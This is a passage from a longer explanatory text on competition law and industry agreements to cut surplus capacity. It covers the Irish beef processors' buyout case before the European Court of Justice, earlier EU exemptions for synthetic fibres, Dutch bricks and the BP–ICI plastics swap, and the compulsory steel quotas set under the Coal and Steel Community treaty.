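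Persuading a jury can be difficult for plaintiffs, as the chicken litigation shows. Buyers claimed that producers had conspired to cut supply, citing two unusual dips in chicken sales. A judge let most of the supply case proceed in 2023, but when one part of it reached a jury, the buyers lost outright. Related criminal prosecutions also failed. According to Easterbrook, prosecutors tried one group of executives three times, resulting in two mistrials and then acquittals, and a case against two companies ended without a trial. He thinks an $8 million settlement from the producer Simmons may have been "a coup" for the buyers.

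Other parts of the dispute continue. In February 2026, an appeals court ruled that the producer Pilgrim's Pride had not reached a binding settlement with the food distributor Sysco (Konnath, *7th Circ. Deems Pilgrim's Price-Fix Settlement Non-Binding*, 2026). The federal government also sued Agri Stats, a company that ran information exchanges among chicken, pork and turkey processors, alleging that the exchanges themselves unreasonably restrained trade. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets out a proposed judgment to end that case. A plaintiff making such a claim must show that sharing the information harmed competition, but need not prove that the processors agreed to cut supply.

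## The Irish beef ruling

Europe's leading case on agreed capacity cuts began when Irish beef processors planned to pay some of their competitors to close. The plan did not fix prices or set sales quotas, and the processors openly explained it to the Irish competition authority. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice still held that the plan restricted competition by object, so the authority did not have to prove that the plan would raise beef prices.

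### The plan

Beef processors buy cattle from farmers, slaughter and debone them, and sell the meat. By the late 1990s the Irish industry had far more plants than it needed. The *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008) gives two main causes. Processors had received heavy support for building and upgrading plants regardless of demand, and they had built for a seasonal peak that later flattened as farmers spread production more evenly over the year. The overcapacity was structural, at about 32% even in the busiest season.

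In 1998 the Irish government and the beef industry's representatives asked the consultancy McKinsey to study the industry. McKinsey recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those that stayed compensating those that left. It estimated that this would save the industry 18 million Irish pounds, and that related efficiency measures would save another 14 million. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999. In May 2002 the ten principal processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan.

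BIDS aimed to remove 25% of the industry's capacity within a year, equivalent to 420,000 cattle annually. It called the companies that would leave "goers" and the rest "stayers". In return for compensation, each goer would agree to:

- shut its plants, and sell the equipment only to stayers, as backup or spare parts, or to buyers outside the island of Ireland
- keep beef processing off the land for five years
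- stay out of cattle processing anywhere on the island for two years

The stayers would lend BIDS the money and recover it through a levy on themselves. Each stayer would pay €2 a head up to its usual volume and €11 a head above that. BIDS based the usual volume on the company's average share of the cattle killed over the previous three years. If the stayers kept their old volumes and took over all 420,000 cattle, the higher rate would bring in about €4.6 million a year. Stayers could still choose their own prices and output, and could add capacity. One processor, Barry Brothers of County Cork, signed an exit agreement in September 2002.

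### A win in the High Court

The Irish Competition Authority told BIDS in June 2003 that the plan was illegal, and sued to stop it. The Irish High Court dismissed the case in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006). Mr Justice McKechnie found no restriction by object because the companies had not agreed to fix prices, share customers or limit output.

He found no proven restriction by effect either. Irish beef production was likely to stay flat or fall, so the remaining plants could process all the cattle. Processors exported 90% of their beef, and imports supplied a quarter of what Irish consumers ate. The authority had not shown that the levy would significantly raise prices or reduce output.

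According to Trstenjak, McKechnie also thought BIDS had failed to show that consumers would get a fair share of the benefits, so the plan would not have qualified for an exemption if it had needed one. A commentary on Irish competition cases published by Mondaq therefore goes a little too far when it describes the court as endorsing "a sector-wide private re-ordering of the market".

McKechnie's view of the closures resembles the first step in the earlier five-plant example, but that example assumed that the remaining plants would compete as hard as before. Removing spare capacity may also make real companies compete less.

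The authority appealed. In March 2007 the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether an agreement like this restricted competition by object. On such questions, the European judges interpret EU law and leave the facts to the national courts, so they had to accept that the overcapacity was real, that market forces were unlikely to remove it soon, and that it would eventually cause heavy losses.

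### Can a cut restrict competition if output stays the same?

BIDS argued that the "object" category covered only agreements so obviously harmful that they needed no economic analysis, such as price-fixing, market-sharing and limits on output. It said an agreement limited output only if the whole market produced less, whereas under its plan some companies would leave voluntarily and the others would meet the demand. The Competition Authority, the Belgian government and the European Commission all replied that the plan was anticompetitive by object.

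Trstenjak agreed with them in September 2008. She was the advocate general in the case, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide. Her main economic argument was that spare capacity gives companies a reason to compete. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of €1 million a year. Those costs come to €20 a head if it processes 50,000 cattle and €10 if it processes 100,000. The owner of a half-empty plant has a strong reason to win more business by offering farmers a better price or charging retailers less. Once a quarter of the industry's capacity has gone, the remaining plants are fuller and their owners have less to gain from competing this way. Trstenjak called this the "buying off" of competition.

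She also tested BIDS's argument on a market with two suppliers. Suppose each can make 100 units a year, customers want 100 in total, and one supplier pays the other to close. The remaining supplier can still meet all the demand, so on BIDS's reasoning the agreement would have no anticompetitive object, even though it creates a monopoly.

This is a good answer to the claim that only total output matters, but it does not show that Irish beef prices would have risen. Trstenjak considered that a separate question. BIDS had argued that lower costs and powerful customers, including Ireland's four big retailers, would keep prices down. She replied that lower costs benefit the processors first, so BIDS would have to prove under Article 101(3) that consumers would share the benefit.

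### How each term affected competition

The European Court of Justice reached the same result on 20 November 2008. It objected mainly to the buyout itself, which it described as a mechanism to encourage competitors to withdraw. The plan would cut the number of processors and remove almost 75% of the surplus capacity. The court said this conflicted "patently" with the principle that each company must decide for itself how to act on the market.

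The judges reasoned that, without the agreement, the companies could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging. In *Appalachian Coals*, Chief Justice Hughes had thought that producers who could lawfully merge should also be free to choose a looser arrangement. For the European judges, the option of merging counted against the agreement, because it was one of the routes the beef companies were trying to avoid.

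The buyout could also have removed efficient plants. Trstenjak pointed out that a company could not close one plant and keep another, so a processor with a modern plant and an old one had to keep both or give up both. Competition would generally have left the most efficient processors in business, whereas the agreement left those that did not take the money. Paying companies to leave should in theory attract the owners with the highest costs, but the ban on closing single plants made that selection less precise.

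The €11 levy made it more expensive for a stayer to grow. BIDS called it the price of acquiring the goers' customers, and the Court accepted that description, but a stayer would pay the same €11 on cattle it won from another stayer. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 cattle to sell, and one processor has reached its usual volume while another has not. The first would pay a levy of €11,000 on these cattle and the second only €2,000, so the company that had been more successful that year would be at a disadvantage of €9 a head. The Court thought this would lead some stayers to freeze their production, although the plan set no quotas.

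Even the €2 rate added to the cost of every animal. Trstenjak left the Irish courts to decide whether it was high enough to affect the stayers' behaviour. The Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) explains why such a levy matters. A company's price normally depends on the cost of making one more unit. A levy on output raises that cost, but a saving in fixed costs doesn't change it. Much of the saving from closing plants is likely to be in fixed costs, so the plan could have saved the industry money and still raised prices until the stayers had repaid their loans.

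The limits on plant and land protected the stayers from newcomers. Building a new plant cost much more than taking over an old one, and the High Court had found that new construction was not economically feasible at the time. It had also found that a newcomer could buy a plant from a stayer or from a company outside BIDS, but Trstenjak thought this affected only how serious the restriction was. BIDS needed the limits because a buyer could otherwise have reopened a closed plant and restored the surplus that the stayers had paid to remove. The Court held that the limits were "obviously intended" to deter new competitors, even though they lasted only two and five years. At most, their short duration might help BIDS win an exemption.

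### A crisis does not change the object

BIDS said that it wanted to rationalise the industry, not harm competition. The Court held that the companies' intentions were irrelevant under Article 101(1), even if they were sincerely trying to remedy a crisis in their sector. The Greek authority gave the fish farmers much the same answer. Such aims can be considered, if at all, only under Article 101(3).

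Trstenjak explained that, at the first stage, a court should consider only circumstances that cast doubt on whether the agreement restricts competition at all. For example, the companies may not really compete with each other, or the agreement may help a new competitor enter the market. Judge Posner defended the sulfuric acid shutdowns on the ground that they helped a new competitor enter. The Irish processors had no comparable argument, because they meant to raise profits by reducing spare capacity and the number of competitors.

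Official encouragement did not help BIDS either. The government had helped pay for the McKinsey study, and the minister's task force had urged the industry to act on it, but Trstenjak noted that nobody had compelled the companies to do so. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had failed with a similar argument.

The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements to restrict capacity are "hardcore restrictions". The Court ruled more narrowly, on an agreement "with features such as those" in the BIDS contract, which combined a buyout with a levy on growth and limits on re-entry.

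### How the case ended

The case returned to Ireland, where BIDS accepted that only the exemption was still in dispute. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Irish Supreme Court sent that question back to the High Court. Mr Justice Kearns, who was fairly sympathetic to the processors, thought the scheme far removed from more objectionable cartels and stressed that BIDS had been open with the authority throughout. If the trial judge found that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits, BIDS would not have to calculate the exact value of those benefits. Mr Justice Fennelly agreed to send the case back but insisted that the High Court consider the exemption afresh, in light of what the European judges had said about the plan's object.

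BIDS now had to prove that the plan met all four conditions. According to the Competition Authority, an agreement must meet them when it takes effect. The companies had not carried out the plan during the litigation, so BIDS needed up-to-date evidence, and the McKinsey study was by then more than ten years old. The European Commission submitted its views on the exemption in 2010. In January 2011, before the High Court had ruled, BIDS withdrew its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, a summary by the authority's successor, the CCPC. The agreement therefore remained illegal, but no court finally decided whether its benefits could have justified it.

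### What Cartes Bancaires changed

Six years after the beef ruling, the European Court of Justice, in *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission* (2014), took a narrower view of what counts as a restriction by object. The case concerned an association that France's main banks had created so that a card from one bank would work in shops and cash machines served by another. In 2002 the association notified the Commission of new fees. One applied to banks that issued many cards but did little to sign up shops or run cash machines. Others applied to banks that issued cards after joining, or that expanded quickly after years of little activity.

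The Commission found that the fees hindered new entrants by both object and effect. The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed about the object, citing the beef ruling for the idea that courts should not interpret "object" strictly. It also compared the fees with the BIDS levy, because a bank had to pay or issue fewer cards, much as a stayer had to pay €11 or stop growing.

The Court of Justice rejected both points. A court may skip examining an agreement's effects only if the agreement reveals in itself "a sufficient degree of harm to competition". A card system needs both cardholders and shops, and a bank that only issues cards benefits from other banks' work in signing up shops. The fees could be a way to make such banks contribute, and that is not harmful by nature. The fees might still drive newcomers out, but that was a question of effect, which the Court sent back to the General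 Court.

The judges then said the beef plan was different because its purpose was to change the structure of the market by encouraging competitors to withdraw and removing surplus capacity. Nobody had shown that the card fees had this purpose. On this reading, the beef plan was a restriction by object because of the buyout and the capacity cut, and a charge on growth like the €11 levy might no longer be enough by itself.

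In 2008, BIDS asked the Court to read "object" narrowly, and the Court replied that the treaty's list of forbidden agreements was not exhaustive. In 2014, the Court said the list's being non-exhaustive was irrelevant to how narrowly courts should read "object". BIDS was therefore partly right about the law, but its plan would still have failed.

Commentators disagreed about how much *Cartes Bancaires* had changed the law. In Chillin'Competition's *10 Comments on the ECJ’s Judgment in Case C-67/13 P* (2014), the competition lawyer Alfonso Lamadrid welcomed the judgment as a warning against overuse of the "object shortcut". In an earlier case about mobile phone companies, the Court had required only that an agreement be capable of harming competition. Nazzini and Nikpay argued in *Object Restrictions and Two-sided Markets in EU Competition Law after Cartes Bancaires* (2015) that the judgment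 clarified the law without fundamentally altering it. The beef ruling partly supports this view, because the Court had already said in 2008 that courts must examine an agreement's effects if its terms are not "sufficiently deleterious".

Lamadrid also had trouble reconciling the two rulings on legitimate aims. The Court counted the fight against free-riding in the banks' favour under Article 101(1), but held that the beef processors' aims mattered only for an exemption. Trstenjak's distinction may resolve much of this. The banks' aim could explain the fees without relying on weaker competition, whereas the processors' aim of higher profits relied on it.

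### Was the harm obvious?

Lamadrid proposed a rule of thumb for future cases: "if it ain't obvious it ain't object". The beef plan might not meet that standard, since McKechnie heard 11 days of evidence and found no restriction of competition at all. Trstenjak had said that a restriction need not be obvious, because a court has to study the agreement's context before classifying it.

Commentators still disagree about whether the object rule is predictable. *EU Competition Law Devours Its Children* calls it "elusive and unpredictable" and warns that it condemns harmless agreements and discourages companies from making useful ones. Ibáñez Colomo (2024), in *Restrictions by object under Article 101(1) TFEU*, considers the Court's approach predictable, with clear limits. For industry-wide buyouts, the second view now seems more accurate, because the Court has condemned one and later used it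 as a benchmark. It is less certain how the rule applies to a capacity agreement without payments to leave or barriers to re-entry. The Commission's "hardcore" label may not settle the matter, either. According to Chambers' *New Developments in the Interpretation of “Restriction by Object”*, the Court held in the later *Super Bock* case, about a supplier controlling its resellers' prices, that a hardcore restriction under the EU's rules for such supply agreements is not automatically a restriction by object.

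Lamadrid doubted that a narrower rule would hinder the authorities much, since an authority confident that an agreement restricts competition should be able to prove its effects. The French case supported this view, because the Commission had also analysed the effects of the fees. The Irish authority had tried and failed to prove effects in the High Court. Since the plan had never operated, it could not point to any actual change in prices.

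## When the EU has exempted agreed capacity cuts

The Irish beef processors gave up before a court could decide whether the benefits of closing plants might justify their buyout. The European Commission had accepted that argument in earlier cases, above all for synthetic fibres in 1984 and Dutch bricks in 1994. It made both decisions under the old notification system, when it could insist on changes before approving an agreement.

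### Synthetic fibres

Europe's makers of nylon, polyester and acrylic fibre had built plants for growth that stopped in the 1970s. They first agreed to cut surplus capacity in 1978, but the plan also shared out deliveries and met objections, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1980).

In October 1982 the main fibre producers, including ICI, Hoechst, Bayer and Rhône-Poulenc, signed a new agreement to cut their capacity by about 18% by the end of 1985, each by a stated amount, and to add none in the meantime. A company would owe the others compensation only if it failed to make its cut, whereas under the Irish plan the companies that stayed in the industry paid those that left.

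The Commission approved the agreement in July 1984, after more than half its term had passed, and let the exemption run to the end of 1985. The approved version covered only plants, so each company still set its own prices and decided how much to produce at the plants it kept. The Commission did not want the companies to exchange individual figures on output and deliveries.

Producers and governments outside the agreement could undo some of the cuts. In January 1983 a British MP asked whether Spain and Portugal, which had followed the talks without signing, would build up capacity before they joined the Community. According to Hansard (1983), the minister, Kenneth Baker, expected no effect on Britain's textile industry, which could still get the fibre it needed. Subsidies were another threat. Two weeks after approving the agreement, the Commission ruled on an Irish proposal to subsidise a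 polyester yarn producer in Letterkenny. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1984* (1984), producers used well below 70% of their polyester yarn capacity in 1983.

### Dutch bricks

Ten years later the Commission exempted an agreement among sixteen Dutch brickmakers, who worked through a foundation called Stichting Baksteen. Demand for bricks had fallen and stocks had piled up. The members agreed to close plants that could make just over 200 million bricks a year, to share the cost of the closures, and to add no new capacity while the agreement lasted.

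The original plan also gave each company a production quota, with fines for exceeding it. The Commission had the brickmakers drop the quotas before granting a five-year exemption. Quotas would have kept efficient kilns partly idle and wasted much of the saving from the closures.

Konrad (2002), a German member of the European Parliament, said in *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry* that the Commission's exemption expressly mentioned only common bricks, while Dutch companies made almost nothing but the more expensive facing bricks. If that is right, the exemption covered very little of what the industry sold. An authority that approves a cut has to define the product correctly and then check that the companies stay within the definition.

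### The swap between BP and ICI

The Commission also exempted several two-company deals. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 December 1986* (1987) exempted one in which the Italian groups ENI and Montedison agreed to close, shrink or convert certain plants. An earlier deal between BP's chemicals subsidiary (BPCL) and ICI shows the Commission's reasoning in more detail.

Both companies made two plastics in Britain, PVC and low-density polyethylene (LDPE), and lost money on them. BPCL wanted to stop making PVC, and ICI wanted to scale back LDPE. But both plastics are made from ethylene, which each company produced in its own expensive plants that had to run nearly full. Suppose an ethylene plant makes 400,000 tonnes a year and has fixed costs of £40 million, or £100 a tonne. A PVC factory that uses 100,000 of those tonnes covers £10 million of the fixed costs. If the factory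 loses £5 million a year, its owner would save £5 million by closing it but would have to find another £10 million for the ethylene plant, so the owner keeps the factory open at a loss.

In August 1982 the companies exchanged businesses. ICI sold BPCL its most modern British LDPE plant and its British LDPE customers, and BPCL sold ICI its most modern PVC plant and its PVC customers. ICI also raised its share of a jointly owned ethylene plant from 50% to 80%. Each company could then close its older plants in the plastic it was leaving, and ICI closed an old ethylene plant as well. The closures removed 23% of British capacity in each of the three products.

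The contracts did not require either company to close any plants, and both companies said the closures would have happened eventually. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 July 1984* (1984) nevertheless treated the closures as part of the deal. A company that had sold its best plant and its customers could not realistically have kept its old plants running. The companies' argument was also awkward for them, because if the plants were about to close anyway, the deal restricted competition very little but also brought few benefits.

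### Would the surplus have gone anyway?

Article 101(3) does not mention surplus capacity. The Commission considered it under the article's first condition, which requires an agreement to improve production or promote technical progress. An agreement to close half-empty plants improves production only if their owners would otherwise have kept them open.

In the fibres case the Commission started from the principle that each company should decide for itself when to close a plant, but it found that the market had failed to reduce capacity. Most of the producers belonged to large groups that could cover their fibre losses from other businesses, and one would expect this to prolong a war of attrition. In the BPCL/ICI case the Commission said that market forces would have been "too slow", but it did not estimate how long they would have taken.

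Its own figures give that claim mixed support. Between 1981 and the decision, the number of PVC producers in the European Economic Community (EEC) fell from 21 to 13, yet total capacity fell by only 3%. BPCL's closures alone came to 3.3%, so the rest of the industry had made no net cuts. Companies left, but their factories seem to have stayed open under new owners. In LDPE, by contrast, capacity fell by 14%, and ICI's closures in Britain and on the Continent account for less than a third of that.

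The Commission also counted social benefits in the fibres and bricks cases, because coordinated closures made it easier to retrain or redeploy workers. It is unclear whether jobs still count as an efficiency. In the 2012 conference talk on restructuring agreements, van de Walle de Ghelcke listed employment and environmental benefits with a question mark.

### What buyers were supposed to gain

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because buyers usually like overcapacity. In both industry-wide cases, the Commission expected buyers to benefit in the short run from continued competition between the members, and in the long run from a healthier industry.

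In the BPCL and ICI case, the Commission reasoned that customers would no longer face the sudden closure of a supplier's plant, and that fuller plants would have lower unit costs. Companies that stopped losing money could also spend more on research.

But prices had gone up since the swap. The Commission called the rises "both necessary and inevitable", since the old prices did not cover costs. It said that market forces had caused the rises and the two companies had merely followed, but it did not estimate what prices would have been without the closures. Lower unit costs do not show how the closures affected prices either, because much of the saving was in fixed costs, which normally have little effect on prices, as the Competition Authority explained after the beef case.

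The claim about market forces had a worse problem. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1994* (1994) found that fourteen companies, including ICI, had taken part in an illegal PVC cartel that began around August 1980. The cartel may therefore have caused some of the price rises that the Commission attributed to the market in July 1984, when it granted the exemption. The Commission had sent inspectors to ICI eight months earlier, in November 1983. Because the cartel began before the swap, it does not show that the swap was harmful, but it does show how little an authority may know about an industry when it approves an agreement there.

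### Clauses the Commission accepted and refused

Under the third condition, companies must show that they need each restriction. According to Vitzilaiou's summary of the Commission's competition report for 1993, an industry-wide agreement may aim only at a coordinated reduction of overcapacity, must leave the companies free in their other decisions, and may not use fixed prices or quotas. The final fibres and bricks agreements fit that description. The Irish plan had no quotas, but its €11 levy discouraged growth in much the same way as quotas would.

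BPCL and ICI had more clauses to defend, and the Commission accepted all of them:

- Each buyer promised to run its new plant for three years. The plants stood inside the sellers' larger sites, and the sellers needed to plan staff and services.
- ICI could veto a resale of the LDPE plant for three years, because it would be operating the plant for BPCL and had to work closely with the owner.
- ICI would buy much of the polyethylene for its plastic-sack business from BPCL for five years, having closed its own supply in Britain.

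The sale of customers also implied that the seller would not try to win them back. The Commission accepted this as justified for about four years, since both companies had needed well over a year to master the technology they had bought. After that, ICI's continental plants had to be free to sell LDPE in Britain, and ICI had to report those sales every three years so that the Commission could check. The exemption lasted fifteen years, to January 1998, far longer than the fibres and bricks exemptions. Such a long term is easier to accept for a permanent transfer of plants than for a promise among most of an industry not to build.

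### How much competition remained

Whether the fourth condition was met depended almost entirely on how widely the Commission defined the market. The table shows the position, after the swap, of the company that kept producing each plastic.

| | BPCL in LDPE | ICI in PVC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of British capacity | 62.5% | 80% |
| Share of EEC capacity | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Imports as a share of British sales | 37% | 30% |
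| Producers left in the EEC | 12 | 13 |

The British figures showed ICI close to a monopoly, with Norsk Hydro as the only other producer. The European Commission treated the whole EEC, or an even wider area, as the market, because the plastics were cheap to transport and most imports came from producers independent of the two companies. That was a reasonable reading of the trade figures, but they did not prove that the producers competed with each other. Norsk Hydro was in the PVC cartel too, along with large continental producers such as Solvay, BASF and Hoechst, whose imports were supposed to keep ICI's prices down.

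The fibres producers had a much larger combined share of their market. The Commission relied on competition from producers outside the agreement, from imports and from other fibres such as cotton. It also relied on the members still competing with each other in everything except plant size. Advocate General Trstenjak's point in the beef case, that spare capacity is itself a reason to compete, weakens this second argument.

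### The stricter view after 2004

By the time BIDS had to prove its benefits, the Commission was asking for much more. In 2010 it submitted written observations to the Irish High Court, only the fourth time it had intervened in a national case in this way, according to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011).

*Competition law enforcement in times of crisis* (Smits 2013) quotes the central sentence of the observations, that in a free market economy "market forces should remove unnecessary capacity". The Commission was blunter in its 2011 paper for the OECD, where it wrote that companies will find it "very difficult" to succeed with a defence under Article 101(3) (quoted in van de Walle de Ghelcke).

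The fibres decision had started from the same principle, but what companies had to prove had changed. In 1984 the Commission could conclude from years of losses that the market had failed. Under the later approach, losses and idle plant show only that there is a surplus, and the companies must also explain why it will not go away by itself. They would presumably need evidence of a standoff, for example that evenly matched owners had lost money for years without anyone closing plant, and that a merger would not have solved the problem. They would also have to show that buyers gain enough to make up for any higher prices. The Commission's 2004 guidelines on Article 101(3) require at least that, and it is doubtful that the fibres or BPCL/ICI decisions would pass on the reasons given at the time.

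Ireland's authority took a similar position in its June 2011 notice. According to *The Legacy of BIDS*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the notice underlines the "high burden of proof" on companies.

Two Dutch schemes faced the same requirements. In 2010 barge operators asked the Netherlands Competition Authority about a plan to lay up ships temporarily so that freight prices would cover their costs. Their committee did not claim that the surplus was structural and, surprisingly, argued that prices would fall. The authority's economists disagreed, and the authority gave a negative opinion. Smits, who was the authority's chief legal counsel, also describes a 2012 agreement, signed by a government minister, to demolish empty offices. Property owners, banks and public bodies planned regional demolition funds, paid for by levies on office space, and openly said they wanted rents to rise.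 The authority did not rule on the whole plan but said it would examine each fund in its regional market. By early 2013 local councils were already backing out.

The office scheme at least dealt with buildings that might have stayed empty permanently. The barge scheme dealt with overcapacity that was clearly cyclical, and it would probably not have met even the looser standard of the 1980s.

### French beef

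A severe crisis does not justify every remedy that companies agree on. By 2001, mad cow disease had frightened French consumers away from beef and prices had collapsed, and that year farmers blockaded slaughterhouses. In October, federations of farmers and of slaughterers signed an agreement that set minimum prices for cows and suspended beef imports.

The European Commission warned the federations that this looked illegal. They said that the agreement would end in November, but secretly continued it. *Commission Decision of 2 April 2003* (2003) held that six federations had infringed what was then Article 81(1) and fined them almost €17 million in total. Most of that was imposed on the FNSEA, the main farmers' union.

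Nobody seriously disputed the crisis, but the agreement removed no surplus and made no farm or slaughterhouse more efficient. It raised the price of French cattle and kept out the foreign beef that would have undercut it. Blocking imports was especially hard to defend, because in the fibres and BPCL/ICI cases foreign supply was one of the main reasons to believe that enough competition remained.

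The Commission did reduce the fines by 60% because of the exceptional circumstances of the crisis, and in 2006 the EU's lower court raised the reduction to 70%. This was unusually generous. In an earlier case against ICI, the same court had refused to treat an industry's losses as a reason to reduce a fine. Cartels generally "come into being when a sector encounters problems", as Vitzilaiou quotes the court, so almost every cartel would qualify for a reduction on that ground.

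### Has anything been exempted since 1994?

The Dutch bricks decision appears to be the last in which the Commission exempted an industry-wide capacity cut. In 2012, van de Walle de Ghelcke listed no later one and asked whether the old decisions were already outdated. Companies can no longer apply for an exemption. The Commission can still clear agreements on its own initiative, but it has not done so for a capacity agreement.

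The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have no chapter on agreements to close surplus plants, though they cover joint research, production, purchasing and several other subjects, including a new chapter on sustainability. In one respect they make such agreements riskier, because they list current and future production capacity among the kinds of information that competitors should be most careful about sharing. An industry can hardly plan its closures without that information, though an independent adviser could collect it and keep each company's figures from the others.

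Some smaller deals are exempt automatically under a separate regulation, also renewed in 2023. It covers many specialisation agreements, in which one company stops making a product and buys it from another, if the companies' combined market share is no more than 20%. Before their swap, BPCL and ICI together had 13.6% of EEC capacity in PVC and 16.5% in LDPE. A similar deal might now need no individual assessment if each company agreed to supply the other and the market was Europe-wide. The Irish processors could not have used this exemption because they held nearly all of their market.

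Some companies may have agreed on closures after assessing the four conditions for themselves, without any authority finding out or objecting. Some capacity agreements since 1994 may therefore have been lawful despite the lack of decisions, but companies planning one have no recent approval to rely on.

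## Compulsory steel quotas under the European Coal and Steel Community

The fibres agreement that the European Commission exempted in 1984 left each company free to decide how much to produce, but that year the Commission itself was setting steelmakers' output. Coal and steel came under a separate treaty, which six countries signed in 1951 and which expired in 2002. Article 58 of that treaty allowed public officials to impose quotas in a crisis, while Article 65 prohibited steel companies from agreeing on quotas among themselves. When the official quotas ended, some companies agreed on private ones to replace them.

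### What Article 58 required

Before setting quotas under Article 58 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (reprinted on EUR-Lex), the Commission had to find that demand had declined, that the Community faced "a period of manifest crisis", and that milder measures, such as influencing public purchases or prices, were not enough. It then had to consult a committee of producers, workers and customers and get the assent of the Council of national ministers. If the Commission did nothing, the Council could order it to set quotas, but only by unanimous vote.

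The article did not define a manifest crisis, so the ministers' consent was the main safeguard. In May 1959 they refused to let the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, declare one in coal, according to CVCE, an archive of European history. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reports that Germany's Ludwig Erhard resisted production quotas, Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheaper American coal, and the French complained that cutting their own output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

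The Commission had to set quotas "on an equitable basis", using studies it made jointly with the industry. It could also charge a levy on output above a reference level and use the money to support companies that were producing less than planned, mainly to protect jobs. The Irish beef processors later designed a similar levy, but theirs paid companies to close. Article 58 did not mention closing plants. Its drafters seem to have had in mind a temporary fall in demand, when sharing out orders makes more sense than it does under structural overcapacity.

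A company that exceeded its quota could be fined up to the full value of the extra steel. Suppose steel sells for 300 a tonne and costs 250 to make. An extra tonne earns 50 if nobody notices, but loses 250 if the Commission detects it and imposes the maximum fine. Cheating then pays only if the chance of detection is below one in six.

Article 65, by contrast, banned agreements and concerted practices that tended to restrict "normal competition", and the Commission had less room to authorise exceptions than under the general European treaty. It approved some deals between individual companies. In 1984, for example, it allowed Arbed of Luxembourg to specialise in long products such as beams while Cockerill Sambre of Belgium concentrated on flat ones. But Article 65 did not let the industry as a whole share out production, even in a crisis.

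### The voluntary limits fail

Steel companies had built new plants in the early 1970s for growth that stopped after 1973. The Commission first tried to manage the surplus without compulsion. According to an editorial note to the European Commission's *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC of 4 May 1977* (1977), its steel policy of December 1976 included discouraging investment that would add surplus capacity.

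From January 1977, under the Simonet Plan, each company promised the Commission to keep its deliveries to levels the Commission suggested each quarter. Formally, the companies promised nothing to one another. These promises did not steady the market, so in 1978 the Commission added guide and minimum prices under the Davignon Plan. The Community also persuaded the main foreign suppliers to restrain their exports.

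Norman Tebbit, a British industry minister, told Parliament how these arrangements broke down (Hansard, 1981). By the third quarter of 1980, demand had fallen sharply and prices had slumped. The Commission proposed tighter voluntary limits. Most producers would accept them, but some, mainly German and Italian, were reluctant, and the producers no longer trusted one another. John Cunningham, speaking for the opposition, said that some companies had been cheating on the old limits at the expense of those that kept to them. The American recovery codes had failed in much the same way.

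The Commission then turned to Article 58. The West German government strongly opposed that much interference in the industry, and the Council needed three meetings and several compromises to reach unanimous agreement on 30 October 1980. The next day the Commission declared a manifest crisis, the first under the treaty.

### How the quotas worked

The Commission gave a quota to every company that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. It calculated each quota by taking the company's best output in the same months of the previous three years and subtracting a fixed percentage. It set limits for crude steel and for four groups of products. With the first quotas, the Commission aimed to keep Community production in the last quarter of 1980 at 14.2% below its level a year earlier, according to Hansard (1980).

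Suppose a company made 80,000, 100,000 and 90,000 tonnes in the last quarters of 1977, 1978 and 1979. Its reference output would be the highest of these, 100,000 tonnes, and a 20% cut would leave it with a quota of 80,000. Using the highest figure protected companies that had just had an unusually bad year. But the formula did not account for costs, so a modern mill and an outdated one with the same production history received the same quota.

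The Commission recruited inspectors to check the companies' figures. Under a separate decision, they could ask for daily production records, staffing logs and invoices for electricity, gas and oxygen. A mill that under-reported its steel output would therefore also have had to account for its electricity use. A private cartel can inspect its members' books in this way only if they all agree.

The first quotas covered nine months, but the Commission extended the system six times. The Commission later gave each company a second quota for deliveries within the Community and required companies to report deliveries by country. From 1984 to 1986 it also set minimum prices for beams and some other products. The quotas on beams ended on 30 June 1988, almost eight years after they began.

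### Did the quotas help to close plants?

Meanwhile, most member states were using subsidies to protect their steel industries from necessary cuts in capacity, according to *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a “Manifest Crisis”*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. A subsidised mill can outlast a more efficient one that has to cover its own costs, so the subsidies prolonged the war of attrition and affected which mills would survive it.

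In early 1981 the governments were still arguing about whether Community money should depend on closures. According to Hansard, Britain wanted aid for redundant steelworkers to go to countries that were cutting capacity, arguing that a closure in one country helped producers in all the others. Most governments had rejected an earlier Commission plan that included sharing out the remaining work, because it would have raised costs and delayed restructuring. Cunningham quoted a Commission figure of 58,000 redundancies in France and Britain.

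Closures in these years don't show that the quotas worked, because weak demand was also pushing companies to close plants. In theory, the quotas could have either delayed closures or encouraged them. They could have delayed closures by raising prices. Suppose an old mill could save 290 a tonne by closing. Its owner would close it at a market price of 280, but would have a reason to keep it open if quotas raised the price to 310. The quotas may have encouraged closures at companies with several mills, because the Commission gave quotas to companies rather than plants. A company with three equal mills and a quota equal to two-thirds of its capacity could close the worst mill and run the other two full, which a company with only one mill could not do.

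The Commission justified the quotas by arguing that steelmakers needed stability while they restructured. In 1984 it still considered it essential to preserve the traditional pattern of deliveries. Preserving it probably slowed the shift of production to better mills, since an efficient producer expands mainly by taking customers from competitors, including in other countries. By 1987 the Commission had concluded that preserving these patterns was inconsistent with a common market. The surplus remained when the quotas ended. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2003) in British Steel's appeal, experts thought the industry still needed to cut capacity quickly to compete internationally.

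The strongest argument for the quotas is that they held off a collapse in prices while governments negotiated over closures and help for workers. It is much harder to show that the quotas sped up closures.

### The beam makers' private quotas

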